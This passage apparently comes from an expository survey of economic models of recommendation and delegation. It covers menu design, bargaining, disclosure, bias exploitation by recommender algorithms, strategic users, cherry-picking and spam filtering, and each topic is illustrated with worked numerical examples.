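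She may also have several fallbacks, such as two internal candidates she could hire if she rejects everyone the search committee proposes. Kartik and colleagues solve this case by treating each stretch between neighbouring fallbacks as a separate problem and joining the resulting menus. In the example with moderate tastes, a second fallback at 0.9 would not change the menu, which already contains 0.9. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) analyses a more general delegation problem in which the agent can choose from a menu of outside options.

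Placing all the options on a single line is a stronger restriction. Flats differ in size, location and price, and two clients who both refuse a flat may want quite different alternatives. Kleiner gives a test for whether a proposed menu is optimal when options have many dimensions and the chooser can refuse. But he does not work out which menus pass it in this kind of bargaining, and he leaves bargaining over rich sets of policies to future work.

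His results on delegation to experts show how much a second dimension can change. Suppose a principal delegates two of the decisions described above, each with a bias of 2/3. If it had to treat them separately, it would give the agent no choice in either, but if it treats them together, it can fix the sum of the two actions and let the agent choose the difference. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) finds that separate rules are robustly optimal for a principal that designs them without a prior belief about what the agent knows, provided each side's ideal action depends on the facts in the same way for every decision. Neither result settles whether a recommender facing a possible refusal would show everything in two or more dimensions.

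### When the recommender can try again

Leaving options off the menu works only if the recommender can keep them off. In the example with moderate tastes, a chooser who refuses everything from 0.77 to 1 reveals that her v is below about 0.39. The recommender would then gain by offering her an option below 0.77. If choosers expect this, some who would have accepted 0.77 will wait for the lower offer.

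Economists know this problem from Ronald Coase, who argued in 1972 that a seller who can keep cutting its price may be unable to charge a high one, because patient buyers will wait for the cut. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2023), Ali and colleagues ask whether a recommender faces the same problem when it makes one offer at a time, can make any number of offers, and cannot commit to later ones. Both sides prefer to agree sooner, and the bargaining ends when an offer is accepted.

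In one possible outcome, close to what Coase described, the recommender starts near 1 and lowers its offer in small steps, and each chooser accepts when the offer gets close to her favourite. If both sides are patient, the result approaches full delegation, so the chooser gets nearly everything she wants even though she never sees a menu.

This advantage is secure when full delegation is already the recommender's best menu and some choosers have favourites at or below the outside option. The original line example, with every v equally likely, meets both conditions. The recommender cannot get more than it would from showing everything, but it can get nearly as much by lowering its offers gradually. Its loss therefore approaches 1/3 in every *equilibrium* (a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its own), compared with 11/27 with a single offer.

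In other cases the recommender may recover its power by making a low offer before a high one, which Ali and colleagues call *leapfrogging*. Suppose v is either 0.4 or 0.6, with an 80% chance of 0.6, and each side's loss is the distance between the outcome and its ideal point. A chooser at 0.4 would accept up to 0.8, and one at 0.6 would accept up to 1. If the recommender shows only 0.8, both accept it. If it shows 0.2 and 1, the chooser at 0.4 takes 0.2, while the one at 0.6 is equally far from both and takes 1. The recommender prefers the second menu because the average outcome is 0.84 instead of 0.8.

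The recommender cannot get the same result by offering 1 first and 0.2 afterwards. As Ali and colleagues explain, if only a chooser with v = 0.6 accepted the first offer, a refusal would reveal that v was 0.4. The recommender would then offer 0.8 instead of 0.2. A chooser with v = 0.6 prefers 0.8 to 1, so she would refuse the first offer and wait.

Reversing the order solves the recommender's problem. It first offers slightly less than 0.2, to allow for the loss from waiting. The chooser at 0.4 accepts, because she expects later offers to be too high for her. The chooser at 0.6 refuses, which reveals her type, and the recommender can then hold out for 1. This would not work for an ordinary seller, because every buyer prefers a lower price and would accept the low offer.

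Ali and colleagues prove a general version for cases where an interval menu is optimal. If both sides are patient enough and an equilibrium exists, then in some equilibrium the recommender does almost as well as if it could commit to that menu. In the example with moderate tastes, the recommender can begin by offering 0, the outside option, as a final settlement. Choosers with v below about 0.39 accept, since they expect nothing better. The recommender then starts again near 1 and lowers its offers only to 0.77, because everyone left would accept that.

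The same example also has an equilibrium in which offers fall until nearly everyone gets her favourite. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what the parties expect of each other, which Ali and colleagues describe as a matter of norms. The recommender's average outcome is close to 0.525 under the norm that favours it and close to 0.5 under the other. If it could make only one offer, it would propose about 0.87 and get an average of 0.516. Being able to make more offers can therefore leave the recommender worse off if choosers expect it to keep lowering them.

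## Is the chooser better off if the recommender learns part of what she values?

Most recommenders know only part of what a chooser values. An estate agent may know a client's budget but not her taste in kitchens. In the original line example, the chooser loses nothing if the recommender has no information about her favourite, v, and loses 1/12 on average if it knows v exactly. Suppose the recommender learns only whether v is above or below 1/2.

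If the recommender learns that v is above 1/2, it shows only 1, because the chooser prefers 1 to her outside option. It loses nothing, and she loses (1 − v)². If it learns that v is below 1/2, all values up to 1/2 are equally likely and higher ones are impossible. Higher values are therefore never more likely than lower ones, so full delegation is still optimal and she takes v. Averaged over both cases, she loses 1/24 and the recommender loses 7/24.

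Now suppose the recommender learns which quarter of the line v is in. It still shows every option if v is below 1/4 and only the option at 1 if v is above 1/2. But if v is between 1/4 and 1/2, the chooser would accept the option at 1/2, so the recommender shows nothing lower.

| What the recommender learns about v | Recommender's expected loss | Chooser's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.333 | 0 |
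| Which half it is in | 0.292 | 0.042 |
| Which quarter it is in | 0.255 | 0.047 |
| Its exact value | 0.167 | 0.083 |

These losses differ between choosers. A chooser with v = 0.6 gets 1 instead of 0.6 as soon as the recommender learns which half she is in. A chooser with v = 0.3 still gets her favourite then, but gets 0.5 once the recommender learns her quarter. If the recommender could make only a single offer, learning which half v is in would also leave choosers worse off on average, raising their expected loss from 0.037 to 0.048.

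### A signal that helps the chooser

The signal can't help anyone in this example because a recommender without it would show everything. If the recommender would otherwise hide most options, learning more may lead it to show some of them.

Suppose four in five choosers have favourites spread evenly between 1/2 and 1. The rest have favourites below 1/2, with values near 0 three times as likely as values near 1/2 and the likelihood falling steadily in between. The recommender's loss is the distance between the outcome and 1, so its expected loss depends only on the average outcome.

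Without a signal, the recommender shows only 1. Choosers with v above 1/2 accept, those below refuse, and the average outcome is 0.8. A compromise would lower that average. If the recommender added 0.2 to the menu, about 14% of choosers would take it instead of refusing, but 16%, those with v between 0.5 and 0.6, would take it instead of 1. Kartik and colleagues give a general test for whether showing only 1 is optimal with this kind of loss. The average density of v between 1/2 and any higher point must be at least as great as the average density between 1/2 and any lower point. Here the average above 1/2 is always 1.6 and the average below is never more than 0.4, so the test is met.

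Suppose the recommender learns whether v is below 1/2. If it is, the density falls over the whole remaining range, so the recommender shows everything and the chooser gets v instead of 0. If v is above 1/2, the recommender still shows only 1. Choosers below 1/2 and the recommender gain, and nobody loses. The falling density makes the recommender strictly prefer to show everything when v is below 1/2. If values below 1/2 were equally likely, a gap in the menu would move choosers up as much as down, and the recommender would be indifferent between showing these choosers everything and hiding some of the lower options.

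| What the recommender learns about v | Recommender's expected loss | Chooser's expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.200 | 0.079 |
| Whether it is below 1/2 | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| Its exact value | 0.117 | 0.079 |

Choosers do best here when the recommender knows something about v but not too much. If it knew v exactly, it would offer each chooser with v below 1/2 an outcome of 2v, which is no better for her than refusing. Choosers with v above 1/2 get an outcome of 1 in all three cases.

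### What would choosers reveal by choice?

So far the recommender has learned about v without the chooser having any say. Economists also study *voluntary disclosure*, where she can prove true statements about herself, for example that her budget is below some amount. She can be vague or stay silent, but she can't lie.

In the original line example, every chooser gets her favourite if nobody discloses anything. But Kartik and colleagues show there is also an equilibrium where everyone reveals v exactly. If all other choosers reveal v, the recommender can treat silence as a sign that v is high and show a silent chooser only 1. She then gains nothing by staying silent, even though choosers would be better off if they all stayed silent.

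In the second example, choosers with v below 1/2 gain by proving it, but a mere claim would not be enough. A chooser with v = 0.6 could make the same claim to get the longer menu. If everyone who stood to gain did so, the recommender would learn nothing from the claim and would go back to showing only 1. Choosers with nearby tastes would therefore deprive those with distant tastes of the compromise. Kartik and colleagues describe a similar case in which a small group near 0 discloses, and no chooser is worse off than if everyone had stayed silent.

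In classic 1981 models by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, every seller ends up disclosing quality. The seller of the best asset proves its quality, which makes buyers think less of sellers who stay silent, so the seller of the next best asset does the same, and so on. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) explains why this need not happen when the other side responds with an offer. A chooser who reveals everything gets an offer that is no better for her than what she would get if the recommender remained uncertain, so she gains nothing from full disclosure.

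They prove that a wide range of outcomes is then possible, from complete silence to full disclosure. For any disclosure rule the chooser could commit to in advance, some equilibrium of voluntary disclosure gives average payoffs arbitrarily close to those the rule would produce. The result covers bargaining over policy without payments, although the recommender in that model makes a single offer rather than a menu. It requires a continuous range of types, or at least that no single type is too common.

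The theory has so many equilibria that it does not predict whether choosers will benefit from being able to disclose what they value. They may gain as much as they would under the best possible rule, or end up worse off than if they could prove nothing.

### When the recommender also sets prices

Much of the economic work on disclosure concerns sellers, who can use what they learn to raise the price. Suppose a seller with no costs offers one product to a buyer whose value for it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the seller knows nothing more, it charges 1/2, and the buyer's expected gain is 1/8. If buyers with values below 1/2 can prove it, the seller charges them 1/4 and still charges everyone else 1/2. Nobody pays more than before, buyers with values between 1/4 and 1/2 can now buy, and the buyer's expected gain rises to 5/32. But if the seller learned each buyer's exact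 value, it would charge that amount and the buyer would gain nothing.

In *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (2019), Ali, Lewis and Vasserman study this kind of problem, including a version where buyers can prove that their value lies in an interval they choose. According to Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, the paper shows that a buyer may do better than if she could disclose nothing.

When a seller has several products, disclosure also helps it find the right one for the consumer. In *Online Privacy and Information Disclosure by Consumers*, Ichihashi (2020) finds that the seller prefers to promise not to use this information to set prices, because consumers then disclose more, but that the promise leaves them worse off.

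Suppose, for example, that a seller has two products, and each is worth 2 to the buyer with probability 0.4 and 1 otherwise. If the seller doesn't know which she prefers, it recommends one at random. It earns 1 if it charges 1 and 0.8 on average if it charges 2, so it charges 1 and she gains 0.4 on average. Now suppose she can tell the seller which product she prefers after it has fixed its price. She has no reason to hold back, and the product it recommends is worth 2 to her 64% of the time. The seller expects this, so it charges 2 from the start and earns 1.28 on average. The recommendations she gets are better, but she gains nothing. She would be better off if she could commit in advance to keeping quiet, and Ichihashi likewise finds that the consumer could gain by committing to withhold some information.

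The example of buyers with low values also applies to recommenders that set no prices. In the second line example, choosers below 1/2 gain by revealing only that they are below 1/2, but would lose that gain by revealing exactly what they want. Ichihashi's result does not apply directly, because it depends on a seller that can ignore information when it sets prices and still use it for recommendations. A recommender that controls only the menu could promise to ignore everything it learns about choosers, which would help them in the original line example but hurt some of them in the second.

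In an intermediate case, a shop charges everyone the same prices but uses what it knows about a customer to decide which products to show her, like the salesperson in the earlier example who shows wealthier customers fewer products.

### Knowing her biases

Being able to refuse protects the chooser less if she sometimes accepts things that aren't worth having. The recommender can then exploit her biases, meaning anything that makes her more likely to take an option without making it more valuable to her.

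Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare the two kinds of knowledge in a simulation. Each day a system selects one video for a user from 1,000 new ones. Every video has five features related to her values, such as genre and storyline, and five related to her biases, such as cliffhangers. Each feature is a number between 0 and 1, and the user has ten matching numbers for her tastes and weaknesses. If D is the distance between her and the video on the five value features, and B is the distance on the five bias features, the probability that she watches to the end is

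e^(−D² − B²)

She gets a reward of 10 − 100D² from watching a video and 0 from doing something else. A close match with her biases therefore makes her more likely to finish a video but doesn't increase her reward.

Four of the systems are designed to get her to finish the video. One starts with no information about her, one with her values, one with her biases and one with both. They learn more from which videos she finishes, by generating 1,000 imaginary users and giving more weight to those whose tastes and weaknesses fit her record so far. A fifth system, included for comparison, is given her values and always picks the video she would like most.

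Across 150 users, the system that knew both values and biases got users to finish an average of about 77% of videos and gave them an average reward of about −2.4. Users of the aligned system finished about 46%, but their average reward was about +3. The two systems have different goals, so the gap between their results does not measure the harm from knowing biases. An aligned system that also knew the user's biases would pick the same videos as one that didn't.

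We learn more about the effect of knowledge from the other three systems. The one that began knowing only the user's values did the least harm of the four at first, because it could get her to finish videos only by choosing ones that suited her. As it learned her biases, it began to choose less suitable videos that she was more likely to finish, and her reward fell. The system that began knowing only her biases exploited them at first, then did less harm as it learned her values. The one that began knowing nothing fell in between. Under all three, her reward moved towards −2.4, its value under the system that knew everything.

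So a recommender that already knows a user's biases can help her by learning her values. But a system that keeps learning from her behaviour will soon learn about her biases too. In another version of the simulation, each refusal revealed one of the user's ten numbers, and a system that began with no information was soon almost as good at getting her to finish videos as one that had full information.

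These results depend partly on the model's symmetry. Values and biases have the same number of features and the same weight in the formula, so the system that knew only values and the one that knew only biases were equally good at getting users to finish videos. If biases had more influence on viewing, a fully informed system would choose videos that matched users' values less well, and users' reward would be lower. Reducing that influence would bring its choices closer to those of the aligned system.

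The harm comes from a different assumption, that only the match with her values affects the user's reward. Whether the reward is negative also depends on the numbers chosen. Watching benefits her only if D² is below 0.1, an average mismatch of at most about 0.14 on each of the five value features. With a less rewarding alternative to watching, the −2.4 could become a gain. On the other hand, Gorman and Armstrong point out that people may dislike having their weaknesses exploited, which the reward formula ignores. They conclude that knowledge of irrationalities is more dangerous than knowledge of values, however powerful the system is. One simulation with these parameters is weak support for such a general claim.

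Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023) show in *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* that a user can even benefit when a platform knows about her bias. In their model, a platform offers a user one product at a time and sets its price. Some low-quality products are *glossy*, meaning an attractive appearance or a delayed cost hides their flaws for a while. The platform learns which products are glossy from data about similar users. The user doesn't realize that the platform knows this, so she infers nothing from what it offers her.

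High-quality products are never glossy in this model, so a glossy product is certain to be bad. If half the products are of high quality and half of the others are glossy, a product that isn't glossy has a two in three chance of being good. The platform can use the same information to help her, by steering her towards products that aren't glossy, or to exploit her, by selling her glossy ones until she notices the flaws.

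The user is better off when the platform has this information if the gloss wears off quickly, because the platform then earns little by exploiting it. She is worse off if the gloss lasts, and a larger number of products then increases the harm, because the platform has more chances to find a glossy one that is profitable. Part of the harm may come from the prices the platform charges, so these results might not hold for a recommender that controls only what she sees. But they suggest that a recommender's knowledge of her biases is more dangerous for a product with delayed costs, such as a credit card, than for one whose flaws appear on first use.

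### Choosers who hide or exaggerate their tastes

A chooser may change her behaviour if she knows that a recommender learns from it. This is unsurprising when their goals conflict, as they do on the line, but *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) shows that it can happen even when the platform has exactly the same goals as its users.

In the model, a platform first shows a new user a mixture of content, then uses what she watches to decide what to recommend from then on. In one example, users belong to either a majority or a minority. Each group has its own kind of content, and both enjoy a third, mainstream kind. The platform classes a user as minority if she has watched any minority content, or if she has watched neither majority nor mainstream content. The later recommendations matter twice as much to her as the first phase.

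Suppose a minority user likes 90% of both mainstream and minority content. If she watches only what she likes, the platform has about a 19% chance of misclassifying her as a majority user, because she may watch something mainstream and nothing from her own category. This risk lowers her expected future enjoyment by about 0.35. Avoiding mainstream content removes the risk and lowers her enjoyment in the first phase by only 0.3, so she avoids mainstream content even though she would enjoy most of it.

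In Haupt and colleagues' equilibrium, minority users also watch everything in their own category, including items they dislike. Under the platform's rule, they have no reason to do this once they avoid everything else, so the example is better evidence for avoidance than for exaggeration. Haupt and colleagues also prove that, with two groups of users, each member of a group would do at least as well if the other members watched honestly. When members exaggerate, the platform overestimates how extreme the group's tastes are, which makes it harder for the platform to recognize an individual user as a member.

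They also surveyed 100 TikTok users in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Nearly 60% said they try to influence their future feed. About 21% make sure to watch the kinds of videos they want more of, and 17% use signals such as likes and follows. One respondent reported watching videos in the "correct" category to the end even when they were uninteresting. Another had a strong interest in religion but kept it off TikTok.

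When asked about a private mode that would not affect recommendations, 28 respondents said they would watch different things, including content they currently avoid, content that would clog their feed, and new kinds they would like to explore. The sample was small and older than TikTok's usual audience, and viewing habits were self-reported. But the answers suggest that some people pass up videos they would enjoy because of what the platform might learn.

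A user can also refuse content to teach a recommender whose objective differs from hers. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models an algorithm designed to maximize the time people spend on it. A user decides deliberately whether to start on an item, but impulse determines how long she continues. One of Shirali's examples is a person at work who wants calm music but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. She listens for longer when the algorithm plays the singer, so its objective favors withholding the calm music.

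If enough listeners would refuse the singer in this situation, the algorithm plays calm music from the start. Otherwise, our listener has to refuse the singer herself to show what she wants. Suppose each round of calm music is worth 10 to her and each round of the singer is worth 8. If she refuses, she gives up 8 now and gains 2 in every later round, so refusing pays only if she looks more than five rounds ahead, counting the current one. In general, if the rewarding item is worth R and the tempting one is worth T, she needs a planning horizon longer than

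R/(R − T)

If the singer were worth 9, the user would have to look ten rounds ahead. She therefore has to look furthest ahead when the tempting option is almost as good as the one she wants, although she also loses less per round by accepting it. If she doesn't look far enough ahead, she keeps accepting the option the algorithm is set up to favor.

Shirali finds that a button for signalling disinterest can make this easier, even if pressing it takes a little effort. Suppose the effort lowers her utility by 1 and the singer's music holds her attention for twice as long as calm music. The required horizon falls from 5 rounds to 3.5, because she can press the button and still listen to the singer some of the time. If the singer held her attention for five times as long as calm music, the horizon would fall only to 4.7, because she would have to refuse the singer more often to make calm music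 the better choice for the algorithm. The button therefore helps her less as the temptation grows. These calculations assume that she knows what each kind of music is worth to her and that the algorithm correctly interprets what she does.

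## What should a chooser infer from the options she was not shown?

In the models so far, the chooser could judge every option on the menu, so she had no need to ask why the recommender had picked it. Often she can't judge the options she sees. A chief executive may not know enough about a division to tell whether its manager's proposal would help the company or only the manager. But she knows that the manager picked it over other projects, which is evidence about the proposal.

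A naive chooser infers nothing from the options she wasn't shown. A sceptical chooser works out what the recommender would have proposed in each situation and uses that to judge the proposal she received. An unaware chooser doesn't know that other options exist, so she never considers why they weren't shown.

The main example in Ali and colleagues shows how much scepticism can matter. Each option is worth x to the recommender and 2 − x to the chooser, and the outside option is worth 0 to both. Across options, x follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so low values are common and high ones rare. The average option is therefore worth 1 to each side, and 86% of options benefit both. The rest, with x above 2, harm the chooser.

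Suppose the recommender has eight options and the chooser cannot judge any of them. The recommender proposes the one with the highest x. The highest of K values averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 2.72 for eight options. A naive chooser accepts, because a typical option is good for her, and loses 0.72 on average. A sceptical chooser refuses, and both sides get 0. The average highest x first exceeds 2 at four options, so a sceptical chooser accepts only if there are three or fewer.

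### Why silence often reveals so little

Grossman and Milgrom's disclosure argument, described earlier, suggests that buyers' scepticism should force every seller to reveal the quality of their product. Suppose quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely, and buyers pay the quality they expect. They would pay 2.5 if every seller stayed silent, but once sellers with a quality of 3 or 4 prove it, buyers would pay a silent seller only 1.5. Sellers with a quality of 2 then prove theirs as well, and silence reveals a quality of 1.

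The argument depends on buyers knowing that the seller has information to disclose. Suppose half of all sellers have never tested their product. Buyers can't tell these sellers from ones hiding a bad result, so they value a silent seller's product at about 2.17. Sellers who know that their quality is 1 or 2 then stay silent, because buyers would value their product less if they disclosed it.

A recommender can prove that an option exists by showing it, but it can rarely prove that it has no others. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has a lower projected lifetime cost. Suppose such a salesman scores a furnace from 0 to 1 on one or more unrelated qualities, with every score equally likely, and shows the buyer a single score of 0.9. If he measured only that quality, the buyer has seen all his results. If he measured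 ten and showed the best, the other nine would average 0.45, and all ten about 0.5. A buyer who knows that the salesman has ten scores can ask for the rest and assume the worst if he refuses, but a buyer who doesn't know how many he has can't tell whether he is withholding any.

Scepticism also makes little difference when the chooser can judge the option in front of her. In the earlier example, the estate agent shows only flat C, worth 3 to the client, and hides A and B. The client may suspect that the agent has something better, but her alternative is worth 0, so she takes C anyway unless she has committed herself in advance to refusing such offers. Her suspicion can change the outcome only if she might refuse, as she might if she didn't know what C was worth.

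### The cherry-picking trap

In the full model of Ali and colleagues, the chooser is *informed* with probability λ, meaning she can judge the proposal. The recommender does not know whether she is informed. A randomly selected option would benefit her on average, so any distrust she has comes from how the recommender selects options.

An informed chooser accepts whatever benefits her. The recommender therefore considers only two options: its favourite in the full set, C, and its favourite among those that benefit both sides, M. They differ when its overall favourite would harm the chooser. Proposing C in that case is *cherry-picking*, and proposing M is *moderation*. The recommender's incentive to cherry-pick depends on the *temptation ratio*, which measures the proportional gain from getting C instead of M. Writing C and M for what the two options are worth to the recommender, the ratio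 is

t = (C − M)/M

Let α be the probability that an uninformed chooser accepts. She accepts C and M equally often, because she can't tell them apart, but an informed chooser accepts only M. The recommender therefore cherry-picks if

t > λ/((1 − λ)α)

Suppose λ is 1/4, C is worth 3 to the recommender and M is worth 1.8. The temptation ratio is then 0.67. If uninformed choosers always accept, the threshold is 1/3, so the recommender cherry-picks. If they accept only one time in three, the threshold rises to 1, so it moderates.

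When there are eight options, an uninformed chooser must *mix* in equilibrium, accepting some proposals and refusing others at random. If she always accepted, the recommender would cherry-pick so often that she would lose on average. If she always refused, cherry-picking would never succeed, so the recommender would always moderate, and she would do better to accept. Her acceptance rate has to make the recommender cherry-pick just often enough that she is indifferent between accepting and refusing. Ali and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is essentially unique.

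With eight options and λ = 1/4, uninformed choosers accept about 17% of the time. The threshold is then about 2, so the recommender cherry-picks only if C is worth roughly three times as much to it as M. It proposes a mutually beneficial option in about 84% of cases, but the overall acceptance rate is only 34%. Informed choosers, who make up a quarter of the total, accept 84% of the time and contribute 21 percentage points. Uninformed choosers contribute the other 13.

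A chooser can have good reason to refuse most proposals even when 84% of them are good. The mutually beneficial option that is best for the recommender tends to give her little, about 0.5 on average, while she loses about 2.5 from a harmful one. At those values, the losses from the 16% of bad proposals roughly cancel out the gains from the rest.

| How the proposal is selected | Acceptance rate | Recommender's payoff | Chooser's payoff |
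|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender selects freely | 34% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Recommender commits to mutually beneficial options | Nearly 100% | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| Random selection | 97% | 0.90 | 1.03 |

Every option in this example is worth 2 to the two sides together, so their combined payoff is twice the acceptance rate. Refusals lose them about two-thirds of what they could share. The recommender would gain about 55% if the proposal were picked at random, regardless of its preferences, because an uninformed chooser would have no reason to refuse. The chooser does best under random selection, since a typical option is worth more to her than the recommender's favourite acceptable one.

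Ali and colleagues see this kind of distrust in the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919. President Woodrow Wilson had negotiated the treaty without consulting the Senate. Critics suspected that Article X, which committed member countries to aid one another, was a ploy to shift authority from Congress to the president. Ali and colleagues suggest that senators might have been less suspicious if Wilson had involved them in the drafting. The case fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because senators who fully understood the treaty could also have objected to its contents.

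### Why a larger full set can hurt both sides

A larger full set is more likely to contain something that benefits both sides, but it also gives the recommender more room to cherry-pick. With one option, there is nothing to select, so the payoffs are the same as under random selection, 0.90 and 1.03. With eight options, they fall to 0.58 and 0.10. Most of the decline starts at four options, when refusals begin.

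As the number of options grows without limit, the recommender almost always moderates, but the acceptance rate falls to 25%, the share of choosers who are informed. As with a fully informed recommender, the chooser's gain from moderated proposals shrinks towards zero, so even a very small risk of a harmful one deters her from accepting.

This extreme result holds only if there is no limit to how much an option can be worth to the recommender. Suppose the best possible option is worth 5 to the recommender, and the best one an informed chooser would accept is worth 2. The temptation ratio then approaches 1.5 as the number of options grows. With λ = 1/4, uninformed choosers accept about 22% of the time in the limit, instead of never. If the best possible option were worth only 3, they would accept about 67% of the time.

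What the two sides disagree about also matters. Ali and colleagues contrast their result with a 2013 model by Yeon-Koo Che, Wouter Dessein and Navin Kartik, in which the two sides disagree only about how the projects compare with the outside option. In that model, if the chooser expects to gain from each project, she can follow the recommender's advice, and additional projects help both of them.

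A recommender that is better at finding options can cause the same problem as a larger full set. In another version of the example, options arrive at random over time, and the recommender decides when to stop searching and what to propose. Both sides prefer an early agreement. If three options arrive per period on average, the recommender doesn't wait long for a better one, and uninformed choosers always accept. If six arrive, it can be pickier, so uninformed choosers refuse some proposals. Doubling the arrival rate lowers the recommender's payoff from 0.907 to 0.504 and the chooser's from 0.097 to 0.063.

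### Making the chooser better informed

In the trap, everyone gains, even the recommender, if the chooser is more likely to be informed, meaning able to judge the recommender's proposals. With eight options, raising the probability that she is informed (λ) from 1/4 to 1/2 doubles the acceptance rate, to about 68%, and both payoffs, to about 1.16 and 0.20.

The proposals don't improve, since the recommender still moderates 84% of the time. But a higher risk of detection discourages cherry-picking, so uninformed choosers can accept about half the time instead of 17% without leading the recommender to cherry-pick more. Once λ passes about two-thirds, uninformed choosers always accept. Further expertise then helps the chooser and hurts the recommender.

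This gives a recommender a reason to educate its audience. Ali and colleagues use it to explain some lobbying, in which industry groups spend heavily on informing regulators even though a well-informed regulator is better at spotting a self-serving proposal. If finding options takes effort, the recommender also works harder as the chooser becomes better informed, up to the same point, because more of its proposals succeed.

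### Broad menus and narrow ones

Suppose a rule requires the recommender to show two options instead of one. An uninformed chooser who accepts has to pick between them blindly. If no chooser is ever informed, the recommender offers its two favourites, whose average x is half a point lower than the top one's. The chooser therefore accepts when the full set has up to six options, compared with three when the recommender shows only one.

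With λ = 1/4 and eight options, the same rule backfires. Uninformed choosers refuse every time, and the overall acceptance rate falls from about a third to a quarter. A recommender that can make only one proposal must choose between winning over informed choosers and exploiting uninformed ones. With two proposals, it can attempt both by pairing a mutually beneficial option with a harmful one. An informed chooser takes the beneficial option, but an uninformed one has an even chance of picking the harmful one.

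The rule still helps the chooser on average. When she is informed, the menu now always has at least one option that benefits her, and sometimes two. Her expected payoff rises from 0.10 to about 0.16, while the recommender's falls from 0.58 to about 0.34.

When the full set is large, requiring the recommender to show a big enough share of it restores trust. If the recommender shows the fraction b that it likes best, the average x on the menu is 1 + ln(1/b). An uninformed chooser breaks even when this average equals 2, so b has to be at least 1/e, or about 37%. Ali and colleagues prove more generally that uninformed choosers always accept above some fraction and always refuse below some fraction.

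Ali and colleagues mention the "rule of three" once used in US federal hiring, which gave a manager three candidates to choose from. Three out of a large pool is a narrow menu by this standard. But the result assumes that the chooser can judge either everything on the menu or nothing, and a manager who interviews three candidates may be able to judge only some of them. Ali and colleagues note that their conclusions change if the chooser has a separate chance of being able to judge each option, because on a long menu she will almost certainly be able to judge at least one.

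### When being shown is good news

A chooser has reason to doubt a cherry-picked selection, but she can put more trust in messages that pass a spam filter working in her interest, since they are more likely to be genuine. *Content Filtering with Inattentive Information Consumers* (Ball, Bono and colleagues, 2022) studies how readers respond to such a filter. The filter receives an imperfect signal about whether each message is legitimate or malicious, then blocks or forwards the message. The reader can accept a forwarded message, ignore it, or examine it first. Examining it takes more effort the more it reduces her uncertainty.

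Suppose the reader gains 1 from accepting a legitimate message, loses 1 from accepting a malicious one and gets 0 from ignoring either. Suppose also that finding out for certain whether a message is malicious would reduce her payoff by 0.69 when the message is equally likely to be good or bad. The paper's formulas then imply that she accepts everything unexamined if at most 27% of forwarded messages are malicious, ignores everything if more than 73% are, and examines messages if the share is in between.

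A better filter may then change nothing. Suppose nine in ten incoming messages are malicious and the filter wrongly blocks one in ten legitimate ones. If it blocks half of the malicious messages, 83% of what it forwards is still malicious, and the reader ignores it all. If it blocks 70%, the share falls to 75%, and she still ignores everything. She starts to examine what it forwards only when it blocks about 73%, and every improvement after that helps her. Ball and colleagues prove that a better filter never hurts the reader if it has exactly the same objective as she does and the share of malicious messages is fixed. Improving the filter also makes no difference as long as its best policy is to forward everything.

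The filter can become useless if its designers care whether the reader makes the right decision but not how much effort that takes, as they might if they are competing on detection rates. Suppose three-quarters of incoming messages are malicious, and the filter's signal would lead it to block 40% of the malicious ones and 20% of the legitimate ones. If it did, 69% of forwarded messages would be malicious, and the reader would examine them. But if she is going to examine them anyway, the designers prefer to forward everything, because that rescues the legitimate messages the filter would have blocked, and she will catch most of the malicious ones through her own effort. She expects this, and since examining messages isn't worth her effort when 75% are malicious, she ignores everything. Both she and the designers would be better off if the designers could commit to blocking messages based on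 the signal.

A more accurate filter solves this problem. In this example, the odds that the filter blocks a malicious message must be more than 2.72 times the odds that it blocks a legitimate one. If it blocks 40% of malicious messages and 20% of legitimate ones, the ratio is 2.67, which is slightly too low. If it blocked 50% of malicious messages instead, the ratio would be 4. A flagged message would then be likely enough to be malicious that blocking it would serve the filter's objective better than letting it through, and the reader could rely on the filter to block it.

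A more accurate filter can leave a reader worse off, even when it shares her goals, if an attacker decides how many malicious messages to send. In the model, he sends as many as he can without prompting her to examine her messages, so 27% of forwarded messages are malicious however good the filter is. A poor filter that forwards everything at least delivers every legitimate message. A better one blocks some of those by mistake, and the attacker sends more malicious messages to make up for the ones it stops.

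### Choosers who do not know what is missing

All these choosers know what kinds of option the recommender might have. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, study a chooser who has never heard of some of them. The chooser might be a senior manager who approves a list of products, and the recommender a procurement manager who buys from that list once he knows what a task requires. She can approve only products she knows about, but he can tell her about others before she writes the list.

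Their main example uses the earlier model of delegation to experts. Only the recommender observes its ideal action, s, and the chooser's ideal is s − β, where β is the bias. If β is 0.2, a chooser who knows every action permits any action up to 0.6.

If the chooser starts out knowing none of the actions near 0.6, the recommender does best to hide those between about 0.43 and 0.77 and reveal the rest. She would like to set the limit at 0.6, but the nearest actions she knows of are 0.43 and 0.77, which are equally far from it. She is willing to permit the extreme option, 0.77, because she has no moderate one to permit instead. The recommender could make her strictly prefer to permit it by moving the upper edge of the gap very slightly closer to 0.6.

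| | Actions she permits | Chooser's expected loss | Recommender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows every action | 0 to 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| The recommender hides the middle | 0 to 0.43, and 0.77 | 0.036 | 0.007 |

Hiding the moderate actions hurts the recommender when one of them would suit it best, and this limits how many it hides. With a larger bias, it hides a wider range. The chooser is still better off than if she picked an action without knowing s, which would give her an expected loss of 0.083.

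Knowing about even one action can protect the chooser. If she already knows about the action at 0.7, the recommender can hide only the actions between 0.5 and 0.7. If she knows about the one at 0.6, hiding anything is pointless, so the recommender reveals every action. Which actions she knows about therefore matters more than how many, since she could know every action below 0.4 and be no better protected.

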